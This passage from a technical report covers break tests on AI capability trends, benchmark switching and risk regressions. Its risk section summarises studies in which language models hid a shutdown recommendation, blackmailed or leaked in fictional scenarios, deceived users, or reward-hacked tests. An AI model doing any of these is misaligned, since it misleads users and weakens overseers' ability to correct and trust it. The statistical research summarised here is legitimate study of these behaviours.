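where RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, RSS₂ is the sum around the two lines, n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients per line (two, an intercept and a slope).

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists index values for models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. When a single line is fitted to these 17, the squared errors add up to 236.8. With separate lines before and after 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, they add up to 133.0. F is (103.8/2) / (133.0/13) = 5.1. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, so 5.1 is evidence of a break. The slope rises from 8.3 to 13.5 index points a year.

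The test assumes that the errors are independent and about equally large on both sides of the date, but neither assumption holds here. The 90% interval for Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110, while the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the last, runs from 152 to 158. The errors also aren't independent, because each record has to beat the previous one and Epoch estimates all the values together.

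### A break at an unknown date

Often nobody knows the date of a break in advance. Richard Quandt (1960), in *Tests of the Hypothesis That a Linear Regression System Obeys Two Separate Regimes*, proposed trying every possible date and taking the one with the best fit. The largest F statistic across many dates will often be high by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). For a line with two coefficients and a search over the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold is about 5.9, compared with 3.0 when the date is known.

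The F statistic of 5.1 for September 2024 is therefore significant if the date came from theory, but not if it came from a search. The release of the first reasoning models is a good independent reason to choose that date, although people proposed it after seeing the trend. Andrews's thresholds also assume a large sample and explanatory variables that have no trend. This series has 17 points and its explanatory variable is time, so simulated thresholds would be safer.

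*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, used this kind of search on its own series. It tried every release date with at least three models on each side and found a break in December 2025. To estimate the doubling time after the break, it searched for the date again in each resampled dataset. Keeping the date fixed gave a narrower interval that understated the uncertainty.

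The next table gives the results of a search on Epoch's 17 records. Each row starts the second line at a different model.

| Second line starts with | Models before / after | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 5 / 12 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 6 / 11 | 9.0 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 8 / 9 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
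| o1-mini (September 2024) | 9 / 8 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 10 / 7 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The F-statistic is largest, at 11.2, when the series is split at Claude 3 Opus. The p-value is 0.0015 for a date fixed in advance, and about 0.02 after multiplying by the 12 dates that leave at least three models on each side. But the slopes before and after the split are almost the same. The second line starts 14 points below where the first would have been by then, because the best score hardly rose in the year after GPT-4. On this reading, progress paused for a year and then resumed at its old pace.

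Moving one model, Claude 3 Opus, to the earlier group changes the result from a pause to an acceleration. The earlier slope is this sensitive because it depends on few models, four of which came out within 97 days in the winter of 2021–22. The estimate of 14.6 points a year has a standard error of about 4, without counting the uncertainty in the index values.

Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden drop and the pause became part of a slow first segment. The best break date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 before it and 15.5 after. Epoch's published measures of fit imply an F of about 10 for the change in slope. Assuming 17 independent and evenly spaced points, the 5% threshold would be 4.6 if the break date were known in advance, but about 9.5 when the date is found by searching. The result only just passes, and it would no longer pass if the errors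 were modestly correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between successive errors, the true variance of the slope change would be nearly twice what the test assumes, and F would fall to about 5.

Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times. A two-line model outperformed a one-line model in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra coefficients. The 90% intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The data therefore favour an acceleration, but its date and size are uncertain.

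### Several breaks

A series that pauses and then recovers may need more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to this case in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error. It then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, with a higher threshold at each step because the search has more freedom.

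The method needs long series. Fitting two breaks to Epoch's 17 data points would require estimating eight values, a slope and an intercept for each of three lines plus the two break dates. A segment could contain as few as three models, and a line fits three points well almost regardless of how the models performed. If the errors are correlated, the method can also misclassify a slow drift away from the trend as a series of breaks.

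### False alarms in simulations

Ho and colleagues analysed models from 2023 onwards in an earlier version of the index and found a break around April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Adding earlier models reduced the factor to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

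Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true capability trend. In a typical simulation, capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Each simulated model had scores on about a quarter of the benchmarks. They fitted their index to these scores and looked for a break in the trend of the leading models.

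With moderate noise, they usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection time depended more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long on average, while a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If someone initially thinks an acceleration is 50% likely, a positive result would raise that probability only to 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. They therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

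The 38% also doesn't account for a sudden switch to benchmarks that favour a new kind of model. In the simulations, each model's capability was a single number, and the benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. Researchers would have to simulate such a switch to find out how often it would produce a false alarm.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared possible trends by how well they predicted later models' results. It covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2.

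The eight candidate curves included a single straight line, a line with one break, several smooth curves that bend upwards, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers compared them using *expanding-window validation*. They fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its error on later models, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. This penalises curves that follow past noise too closely, since they tend to predict badly. The main measure was the error over the next six months.

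Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The results held when the researchers used only major releases, and when they filled in the days between releases so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. However, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

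Expanding-window validation fits each curve only to earlier scores, but the people who chose the curves could draw on what they knew of later ones, so the comparison isn't completely blind. By April 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had done well, which made this split an obvious one to try.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting it best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI gives two possible explanations. One is that recent training has not focused on the benchmark's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The other is that the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the comparison might have missed a break.

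Reasoning training can't easily explain the whole acceleration, because non-reasoning models sped up first. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6. But the second figure is an average. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5.

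Other changes in training may have helped both groups. Epoch notes that developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning around the same time. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of the trend, which would make the following year look slow and the recovery look fast.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that METR's time horizons follow two overlapping S-curves. In this model, progress in base models was fastest in November 2024. Gains from reasoning kept the total rising, and are projected to grow fastest in June 2026 and then slow as well. Together, the two curves produce an apparent acceleration without any break. Their forecasts are nearly the same as those of METR's exponential trend until July 2026, so earlier data can hardly distinguish between them. METR's later estimates also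 help little, because the leading models are close to the limit of what its January suite can measure.

### Did the benchmarks change at the same time?

The break coincides with the arrival of new benchmarks, as we would expect if a change of tests caused the acceleration. Ho and colleagues list release dates for 39 benchmarks. Of these, 22 came out on or after 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch's best estimate of the break date. Only one, GPQA, came out in the 17 months before 11 April.

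The new benchmarks could have distorted the index if they favoured the skills that were improving fastest. A model that is especially good at mathematics and coding gets a higher overall value when more of the benchmarks test those skills. Models from 2023 would gain less from the change, so the series would become steeper.

This coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because people write harder benchmarks when models improve, so a real acceleration could have caused the wave of new tests. Release dates are also only a rough guide to when a benchmark affects the index, because people often run older models on new tests. A better check would measure how much each benchmark contributes to each model's estimate and look for a sudden shift around the break date.

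### Does the break survive without some of the benchmarks?

Another check is to leave out one benchmark at a time, refit the index and see whether the break remains. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, but they reported only the overall pace of progress, which can be the same whether or not progress sped up partway through. Epoch's later studies removed or resampled models rather than benchmarks.

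Refitting the model without some of the benchmarks is easy, because the code is public and the fit is quick. Leaving out all the mathematics benchmarks, then all the coding ones, and finally every benchmark released since April 2024 would be more informative than removing single benchmarks. Removing only one would not be enough, because 22 new ones arrived in little over a year and the others could preserve any distortion.

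The last version would leave too few difficult tests to measure the strongest recent models, but GPQA and the first ARC-AGI should cover the period around the break. If the acceleration disappeared, the new benchmarks would probably be the cause, but if it remained, they could explain at most part of it.

Epoch's mathematics index is a partial version of this check. It covers only mathematics and still shows an acceleration. But it includes FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, both released after April 2024, so it cannot rule out an effect from new benchmarks.

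### Does it appear on a test that stayed the same?

METR's original suite provides the best evidence that the acceleration was real. METR estimated every model's time horizon on the same 170 tasks, so the test didn't change partway through the series. The doubling time was still shorter for models released since 2024 (109 days) than for the whole period since 2019 (196 days).

The apparent acceleration could come from combining two kinds of test in one suite. The earliest models could complete only single steps that take a few seconds, while later models' estimates depend on longer tasks. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models, steady progress would seem to speed up when the estimates switch from short tasks to longer ones.

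The timing makes this unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, well beyond the single-step tasks. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, the longest horizon then reached 19 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled every 258 days in the first period and every 132 days in the second. Starting the first period with GPT-3 in 2020 instead of GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 213 days, so the acceleration does not depend on the slow year after GPT-4.

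Fithian's finding that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty does not explain the acceleration either. It implies that horizons should rise unusually easily in that range, but the leading models were in that range during the slower period and above it for most of the faster period.

WeirdML V2 also gave every model the same tasks, but its results suggest there was no acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding if progress sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers trained for. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can check, which suits reinforcement learning, while WeirdML allows few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI likewise warns that the three measures that show an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, so progress may have sped up less elsewhere.

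METR's evidence therefore supports a real acceleration in software tasks. It does not establish that AI began improving twice as fast at everything, which a reader might infer from the change in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Do models with scores on both tests show it?

The fourth check compares scores from models that took both the old and the new test. If the acceleration is real, it should appear on both tests, but if the new test created it, it should appear only on the new one.

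METR's two suites come closest to this. The doubling time since 2023 is 1.52 times the doubling time since 2024 on the old suite, and 1.48 times on the new one. Progress looks faster on the new suite in both periods, but the acceleration is no larger. However, the suites share many tasks, so the new result does not independently confirm the old one.

For the Epoch Capabilities Index, researchers would need to fit two indexes to the same models, one using benchmarks from before April 2024 and one using later ones. A bend in the relationship between the two would show that the newer tests stretch the scale. None of the studies above reports this comparison, which would be hard to do well because few models score in the informative middle range on both old and new tests.

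Across nine models from 2023 and 2024, a difference of one logit on MMLU-Pro corresponded to a difference of about one logit on MMLU, so replacing MMLU with MMLU-Pro would not by itself have created a false acceleration. This is some indirect evidence about the index, but those two tests are much more alike than the index's older and newer benchmarks.

### Does a capability scale have equal units?

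Progress accelerates when models gain more units per year than before. Even if the tests never change, that comparison means little unless the units are the same size all along the scale. Nobody has established this for a general measure of AI capability. A higher score may reliably identify the better model without showing how much better it is.

Rescaling part of the index can remove an acceleration. If every index point below the level reached in April 2024 counted as 1.85 points, Epoch's two lines would have the same slope. The models' order and benchmark scores would not change.

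The index gets its units from the S-curve fitted to benchmark scores, and Epoch assumes that this curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from difficulty and steepness. If newer benchmarks follow a different shape, the index may stretch one part of the scale and compress another. Without an assumption about the shape, the scores can rank models but can't determine the distances between them.

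Time horizons have a natural unit, but the size of the acceleration still depends on the scale used. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 for GPT-5. It gained about 12 times as many minutes per month in the second interval as in the first, but doubled only about twice as often.

One reply is that a scale can be useful without measuring capability in equal steps. If the trend continues, a shorter doubling time means that models will reach month-long tasks sooner, whether or not each doubling represents the same increase in intelligence. This prediction requires only a reliable measure of task length.

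An alternative scale could remove a sharp break only if its units changed size at exactly the level that the leading models reached in April 2024, which would be a strange coincidence. But a gradual change in the units could straighten a gradual curve. It is hard to tell from Epoch AI's 17 data points whether the acceleration was a sharp break or a gradual curve, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its search for a break did not include a comparison with smooth exponential growth.

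Researchers can also try different curves. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, but they did not report whether the 2024 break then had the same size and date as with the S-curve. Even if it did, the result would not fully answer the objection, because both versions assume that all benchmarks share one basic shape.

Some conclusions depend only on how the models rank. In the September 2026 edition of the index, o1 is 5 points above GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released ten weeks after o1, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Stretching or compressing the scale could not reverse that order. The claim that reasoning models started ahead is therefore more secure than the claim that they then improved twice as fast, although a different mix of benchmarks could still change the ranking.

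## Break dummies and false jumps in risk regressions

If a capability series is wrong, so is any risk regression based on it. When a switch to a harder test makes newer models look weaker than they are, the regression may show almost no relationship between capability and risk, or a sudden rise in risk that never happened.

### Published studies of risk and capability

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn benchmark scores into risk estimates, and it uses expert judgement instead of a regression. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The capability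 variable is the hardest task an AI system can complete on Cybench or BountyBench, two cybersecurity benchmarks with 40 tasks each.

There are no data on how an attacker's success depends on these scores. Nine cybersecurity experts therefore estimated each factor in one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, for AI systems of increasing ability. Language models simulating experts made the estimates for the other eight risk models. With the best AI of 2025, which completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They were much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

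This method does not yet handle a change of benchmark. The scale ends at the hardest task, so all models that have saturated the benchmark get the same risk estimate, however much their abilities differ. Moving to a harder benchmark would require either a link to the old one or a new round of estimates, and the ransomware model alone took 50 estimates per expert. The choice of benchmark also seems to affect the experts' estimates, which rose more steeply between the easiest and hardest tasks on BountyBench than on Cybench, perhaps because the BountyBench tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. The paper leaves combining several benchmarks into one underlying ability to future work.

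For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute placed 23 language models in 11 simulated situations where a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They randomly varied 12 features of each situation, collected over 600,000 samples and fitted logistic regressions, which predict the log-odds of the behaviour. A conflict between a model's goals and those of humans had a larger effect on more capable models, though individual models varied a lot.

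Most of that study is safe from measurement breaks, because it compares each model with itself under different conditions. Only the comparisons between weak and strong models need a capability variable. For these, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by METR's time horizons and repeated the analysis with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second measure is a good check, but grouping alone doesn't protect against breaks, because an unlinked switch to a harder test could still put a strong new model in the same group as a weak old one.

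Another way to avoid a break is to give every model the same test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models from 2024 and 2025 the same 500 MMLU questions and all of GPQA Diamond, then averaged the two results. Models with higher scores completed more customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to refrain from blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Small samples were unreliable in this study, where two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models and 0.02 across 18.

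Studies of *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the tests without doing what the user wanted, have differed on whether more capable models do it more or less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks and compared their results on visible tests with those on hidden tests of the same features. The gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and the more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. However, newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

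The developer and the type of task may matter as much as capability. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) measured how often nine models deceived users when the situation gave them a reason to. On coding tasks, the rate was 28% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5, but it fell from 44% to 22% between the smaller and larger versions of DeepSeek V4. On tasks that involved reporting tool results, Haiku had a higher rate (67%) than Opus (36%).

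None of these designs joins an old capability test to a new one. Studies of real-world incidents may not use a capability variable. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, combines incident reports with data on reporting delays, media attention and how widely people use a technology. But a study that relies on MMLU or GPQA will need a harder test to cover newer models, and will then have to deal with the break.

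### How an unlinked switch changes the slope

Take the five models from the opening section, whose abilities rise in steps of half a logit while the series switches to a harder test after the third. Suppose that risk, in arbitrary units, depends on true ability C alone:

y = β₀ + β₁C, with β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 2.

| Model | True ability (C) | Observed logit (x) | New test (D) | Risk (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
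| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 |

The new test is g = 1.5 logits harder, so the last two models' observed logits are 1.5 below their true ability. Regressing risk on the observed logits gives a slope of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, but the true slope is 2. Here 0.5 is the sum of the products of the deviations of observed logits and risk from their means, and 0.7 is the sum of the squared deviations of observed logits. The regression explains only 4% of the variance in risk, although capability determines risk exactly.

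To see where the error comes from, write the observed logit as x = C − gD, where D is 0 on the old test and 1 on the new one. Substituting C = x + gD into the risk equation gives

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₁gD.

The researcher has left out the last term, so its effect gets mixed into the slope, because the models on the new test have lower observed logits and higher risk, on average, than the others. A larger gap can reverse the slope's sign. With a gap of 3 logits, about the gap between GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam when the exam came out, the estimated slope would be −0.93, and more capable models would appear to be safer.

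Rank correlations, which many of these studies use because they don't depend on the scale, have the same problem. Switching tests changes the order of the models as well as the distances between them. In the table, risk has a rank correlation of 1 with true ability but only 0.21 with the observed logits.

### Adding a break dummy

A *break dummy* is a variable that is 0 before a given change and 1 after it, like D in the table. Adding it to the regression gives

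y = 1 + 2x + 3D,

which fits all five models exactly and restores the true slope of 2. The coefficient of 3 is β₁g, or 2 × 1.5. It converts the difference in difficulty between the tests into units of risk.

This coefficient is easy to misread as showing that newer models are 3 units riskier than older ones of the same capability. The first and fourth models both have an observed logit of 0.5, and their risks are 2 and 5. But the fourth model is actually 1.5 logits more capable than the first, which accounts for the whole difference in risk.

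The dummy should indicate which test produced each score, because release dates can be misleading when people run the old and new tests side by side. If the researcher mistakenly marked the third model as tested on the new benchmark, the estimated slope would be −0.4, which is worse than the estimate with no dummy.

### When risk really does jump

Now suppose the last two models are also 1 unit riskier than older models of the same ability would be, perhaps because a new training method makes them more willing to deceive. The five risks become 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The regression still gives a slope of 2, but the coefficient on the dummy rises from 3 to 4. It now has two parts:

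γ = β₁g + δ,

where γ is the coefficient on the dummy and δ is the real jump in risk.

The regression can estimate only the combined effect of the gap and the jump. A gap of 1.5 logits and a jump of 1 fit the data perfectly, but so do a gap of 2 logits and no jump, or no gap and a jump of 4. Adding more models wouldn't help if each took only one of the tests, because all these combinations would fit every new data point equally well.

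A researcher can separate the two parts of the coefficient by using a model with scores on both tests. The third model has a logit of 1.5 on the old test and would have 0 on the new one. This gap of 1.5 logits accounts for 2 × 1.5 = 3 units of the coefficient and leaves a real jump of 1. The researcher needs only this model's score on the new test, since its risk is already in the data.

A biased link biases the estimate of the jump. Suppose the overlapping model is one that the test makers used to filter out questions, as in Humanity's Last Exam, which lowers its score. If the lower score makes the gap look like 2 logits instead of 1.5, the estimated jump is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, when the real jump is 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

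A change in how risk is measured can add a third part to the coefficient. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking generally declined as models solved more of its programming problems, but cautions that the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks. Researchers might respond by replacing the risk test as well. If they replaced both tests at once, the coefficient would also include the difference between the old and new risk tests, so they would need an overlap for those too.

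### When the slope changes

A single dummy works only if one logit on the new test represents the same gain in ability as one logit on the old test. Suppose the new test is twice as steep (α = 2), as in an earlier example. The fourth and fifth models then have logits of 1 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 1, while their risks are still 5 and 6. Risk therefore increases by 1 unit per logit on the new test, instead of 2 units.

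A regression with only the dummy averages the two slopes and gives 1.5, which is wrong for both tests. The solution is an *interaction term*, the product of the dummy and the score, which gives the new test its own slope:

y = 1 + 2x + 3D − 1 × (D × x).

The coefficient of −1 equals β₁(1/α − 1) = 2 × (1/2 − 1). A researcher could mistake it for evidence that risk now grows half as fast with capability, when only the size of a logit has changed. As with the jump, telling the two explanations apart requires models with scores on both tests, but here at least two are needed.

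Once the regression includes an interaction, the coefficient on the dummy gives the difference between the two lines only at an observed logit of 0, which is a score of 50%. The difference is 3 there, 2 at a logit of 1 and 1 at a logit of 2. Researchers who report a single size for the break should therefore state the score at which it applies.

The interaction also leaves the regression with four coefficients to estimate from five models. Two of those models are on the new test, and a line fits any two points exactly, so the exact fit is no evidence that the slope changed.

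### When a new test and a new training method arrive together

Researchers often want to estimate the separate effects of a new test and a new training method. But if the models scored on the new test are exactly the ones trained with the new method, the two dummies are identical. This is perfect *collinearity*, and no regression can separate the two effects. Statistical software usually drops one of the dummies, sometimes with only a short warning, and the coefficient on the other then includes both effects.

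A few exceptions make it possible to calculate the effect of the new test, but the estimate is still unreliable. Suppose there are ten models on the old test, none of them reasoning models, and ten on the new test, nine of them reasoning models. Leaving capability aside, the estimated effect of the new test then comes entirely from comparing the one non-reasoning model on the new test with the ten on the old test. The estimate's standard error is about 2.3 times what it would be without the dummy for reasoning, and the estimate is wrong if that one model is unusual in some other way.

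A new benchmark is likely to arrive at the same time as a new kind of model, as harder benchmarks and reasoning models did in 2024. The best remedy is to create more exceptions to this pattern by running some older non-reasoning models on the new test and some reasoning models on the old one. Both kinds are needed because a link between scores on the two tests that works for one kind can be far off for the other, as it was for o3-mini.

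A dummy can also pick up a gradual trend unrelated to any particular date. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, used dummies to estimate how three model releases affected their output. As a check, it replaced them with a dummy for August 2025, when no model came out. This placebo had a coefficient of −0.236 (p < 0.001), an effect as large as those of the real releases. The study concluded that its dummies were measuring drift over time instead of the effect of better models.

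Researchers could run the same check on risk regressions by adding dummies at placebo dates, when neither the test nor the training method changed. If the placebo coefficients are as large as the coefficient at the real break date, researchers shouldn't interpret the latter as a jump. Passing the check would not show whether a jump came from the test or the models, because both changed at the real date.

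### Noise in the capability scores

The scores so far have had no random error, but real scores have some, even on fairly long tests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) calculates that one model's lead of 10.8 points on a benchmark with 731 public tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 6.4 to 15.2 points.

Random error in the risk measure makes a regression less precise, but random error in the capability variable also makes the slope too flat. In a large sample, the estimated slope is approximately

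β₁ × V / (V + s²),

where V is the variance of the models' true abilities and s is the standard error of each ability estimate. In the example, V is 0.5. If s is 0.3 logits, which is realistic for a test of 200 questions near its ceiling, the slope in a large sample of models with the same spread would be about 1.7 instead of 2.

A researcher might add a break dummy to correct another bias, but it can make this one worse, as it does here. The dummy removes the difference in average ability between the two groups, so the slope depends only on differences between models that took the same test. The variance within the groups is just 0.125, and the slope falls to about 1.2.

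Noise can create a false jump in risk even when the link between the tests is perfect. Suppose the researcher puts all the scores on one scale and then adds a dummy to check whether newer models are riskier than their capability would predict. The newer models are 1.25 logits more capable on average, which should account for 2.5 units of risk. But noise flattens the estimated slope to 1.2, so the capability difference accounts for only about 1.5 units, and the dummy gets a coefficient of about 1. This false jump is as large as the real one in the earlier example.

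The best protection against measurement error is a longer test on which most models score in the middle of the range. If the researcher knows s, the standard deviation of the error, dividing the slope by V/(V + s²) corrects it on average, where V is the variance of true capability. If the regression has a dummy, V is the variance within the groups. A single saturated benchmark such as MMLU, which Zhao and colleagues call a "coarse proxy" for capability, is a poor choice even though it avoids a break.

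*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines whether additional training makes models misbehave. It also checks whether the training made them less capable, since a weaker model might give a harmful answer by mistake. To account for noise, it reports a confidence interval for each change in capability, and it flags any model whose score falls by more than 5 points. This threshold is a reasonable warning sign, but its strictness depends on the starting score. A drop from 50% to 45% is 0.2 logits, while a drop from 95% to 90% is 0.75.

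### Link error in the standard error

As with PISA, testing more models on the new test alone does not reduce the link error. The estimated jump in risk is the coefficient on the dummy minus the part that comes from the tests:

δ = γ − β₁g.

If the researcher estimates the link g from separate data, the standard error of the jump is approximately

√(SE² + (β₁ × LE)²),

where SE is the standard error that the regression would give if the link were exact, and LE is the link error. Ordinary regression software treats the linked scores as known and reports only SE.

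The next table uses the link errors calculated earlier for 200-question tests. It assumes an SE of zero and an estimated jump of 1, so all the uncertainty comes from the link.

| Models with scores on both tests | Link error (logits) | Standard error of the jump | 95% interval for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three models | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Third model only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
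| One model, at 99% on the old test | 0.79 | 1.58 | −2.1 to 4.1 |

The data would clearly show a jump in risk if three models had taken both tests. If only one had, and it scored near the old test's ceiling, the data would be compatible with a jump four times as large or with a fall in risk. Software that ignored the link error would report the same confidence in every case.

If the regression has no dummy, the link error affects the slope instead. A link that is 0.23 logits too large makes the newer models look more capable than they are, so the same rise in risk is spread over a larger rise in capability. In the example without a jump, the slope falls from 2 to 1.75. Analysts can account for uncertainty in the link by drawing many plausible values for it, rerunning the regression with each, and adding the variation between the results to the usual standard error.

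### Comparing the remedies

The next table compares four regressions fitted to the five models, without noise and with the correct link. Each forecasts the risk of a sixth model with a true ability of 3 logits, which would have an observed logit of 1.5 on the new test. The true risk is 7 without a jump in risk and 8 with one.

| Regression | Slope, no jump | Forecast, no jump | Slope, jump of 1 | Forecast, jump of 1 |
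|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked scores | 0.71 | 4.4 | 0.29 | 4.6 |
| Unlinked scores with a dummy | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Linked scores | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Linked scores with a dummy | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

A break dummy on unlinked scores is enough for forecasting as long as later models take the same new test, whether the coefficient of 4 comes from the test, the models or both. But a researcher who treats the dummy only as a correction for the test would see that the slope is still 2 and wrongly conclude that the relationship between capability and risk had not changed, although newer models had become riskier. The dummy also has to be estimated again after each change of benchmark, so for a while there is no basis for a forecast.

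Linking the scores puts all the models on one scale and allows forecasts across the next switch. Without a dummy, however, the regression attributes a real jump to capability, so the slope becomes 2.6 and the forecast error grows as models improve. At an ability of 5 logits, the regression predicts a risk of 13.5 when the true value is 12. Linked scores with a dummy for the newer models give the right answer in both cases, but only if the link is accurate and the scores have little noise.

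A *joint model* adds an equation for risk to the kind of fit that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. Uncertainty in the scores and in the link between benchmarks then carries over into the risk estimates automatically, so the slope need not be too flat. Like the index, a joint model needs AI models whose scores connect the old and new benchmarks.

Another weakness of joint models is that the risk data affect the capability estimates. Suppose a new AI model's scores put its ability at 2 logits, with a standard error of 0.5. The risk equation then predicts a risk of 5, but the measured value is 7. If risk normally varies by about 1 unit around its predicted value, that measurement suggests an ability of 3 logits, also with a standard error of 0.5. The joint model would estimate 2.5 logits, which predicts a risk of 6. Half of the unexpected risk would disappear because the AI model's estimated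 ability had risen. More capability scores would reduce this effect. The researcher could also estimate capability from the scores alone, but would then have to correct the slope for noise in those estimates.

*Separate regressions* for the old and new tests make the fewest assumptions. They give the same slopes as a single regression with a dummy and an interaction, and they need no link between the tests. They suit a study only of whether more capable models are riskier within each period. But they can't show whether risk jumped between the periods, and their slopes may differ because the tests use different scales. Each regression also includes fewer models, which makes chance correlations more likely. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, between two safety scores that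 were unrelated across all 18.

### Forecasts and safety thresholds

Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards before its models reach a risk of 8. If ability kept rising by half a logit per model and risk didn't jump, the seventh model would reach this level. The regression on unlinked scores predicts that the sixteenth will. The developer would expect eleven more models before it needed the safeguards, when it had two.

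A threshold written as a benchmark score has a similar problem. In the example, a risk of 8 corresponds to 97% on the old test and 88% on the new one. If the developer changed tests but kept the threshold at 97%, a model would reach a risk of 11 before it triggered the safeguards. A threshold based on a benchmark should therefore come with a method for converting it if that benchmark is retired.

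Errors can grow when several parts of a risk estimate depend on the same benchmark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing thresholds for cyberattacks on expected harm, calculated as the number of attacks times the chance of success times the harm per success. An attack succeeds only if every required step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for the steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and switching benchmarks without linking the old and new scores lowers the estimate for each step from 80% to 70%. The estimated chance of success drops from 33% to 17%, which roughly halves the estimated harm.

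Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for AI that automates AI research, under which a developer would measure the normal trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. This makes the threshold especially sensitive to a change of test, which could hide a large acceleration. In the five-model series, the trend on the old test predicts a logit of 2 for the fourth model. On the new test, the model's unlinked score would exceed that trend only if its ability rose by more than 2 logits, four times the usual step.

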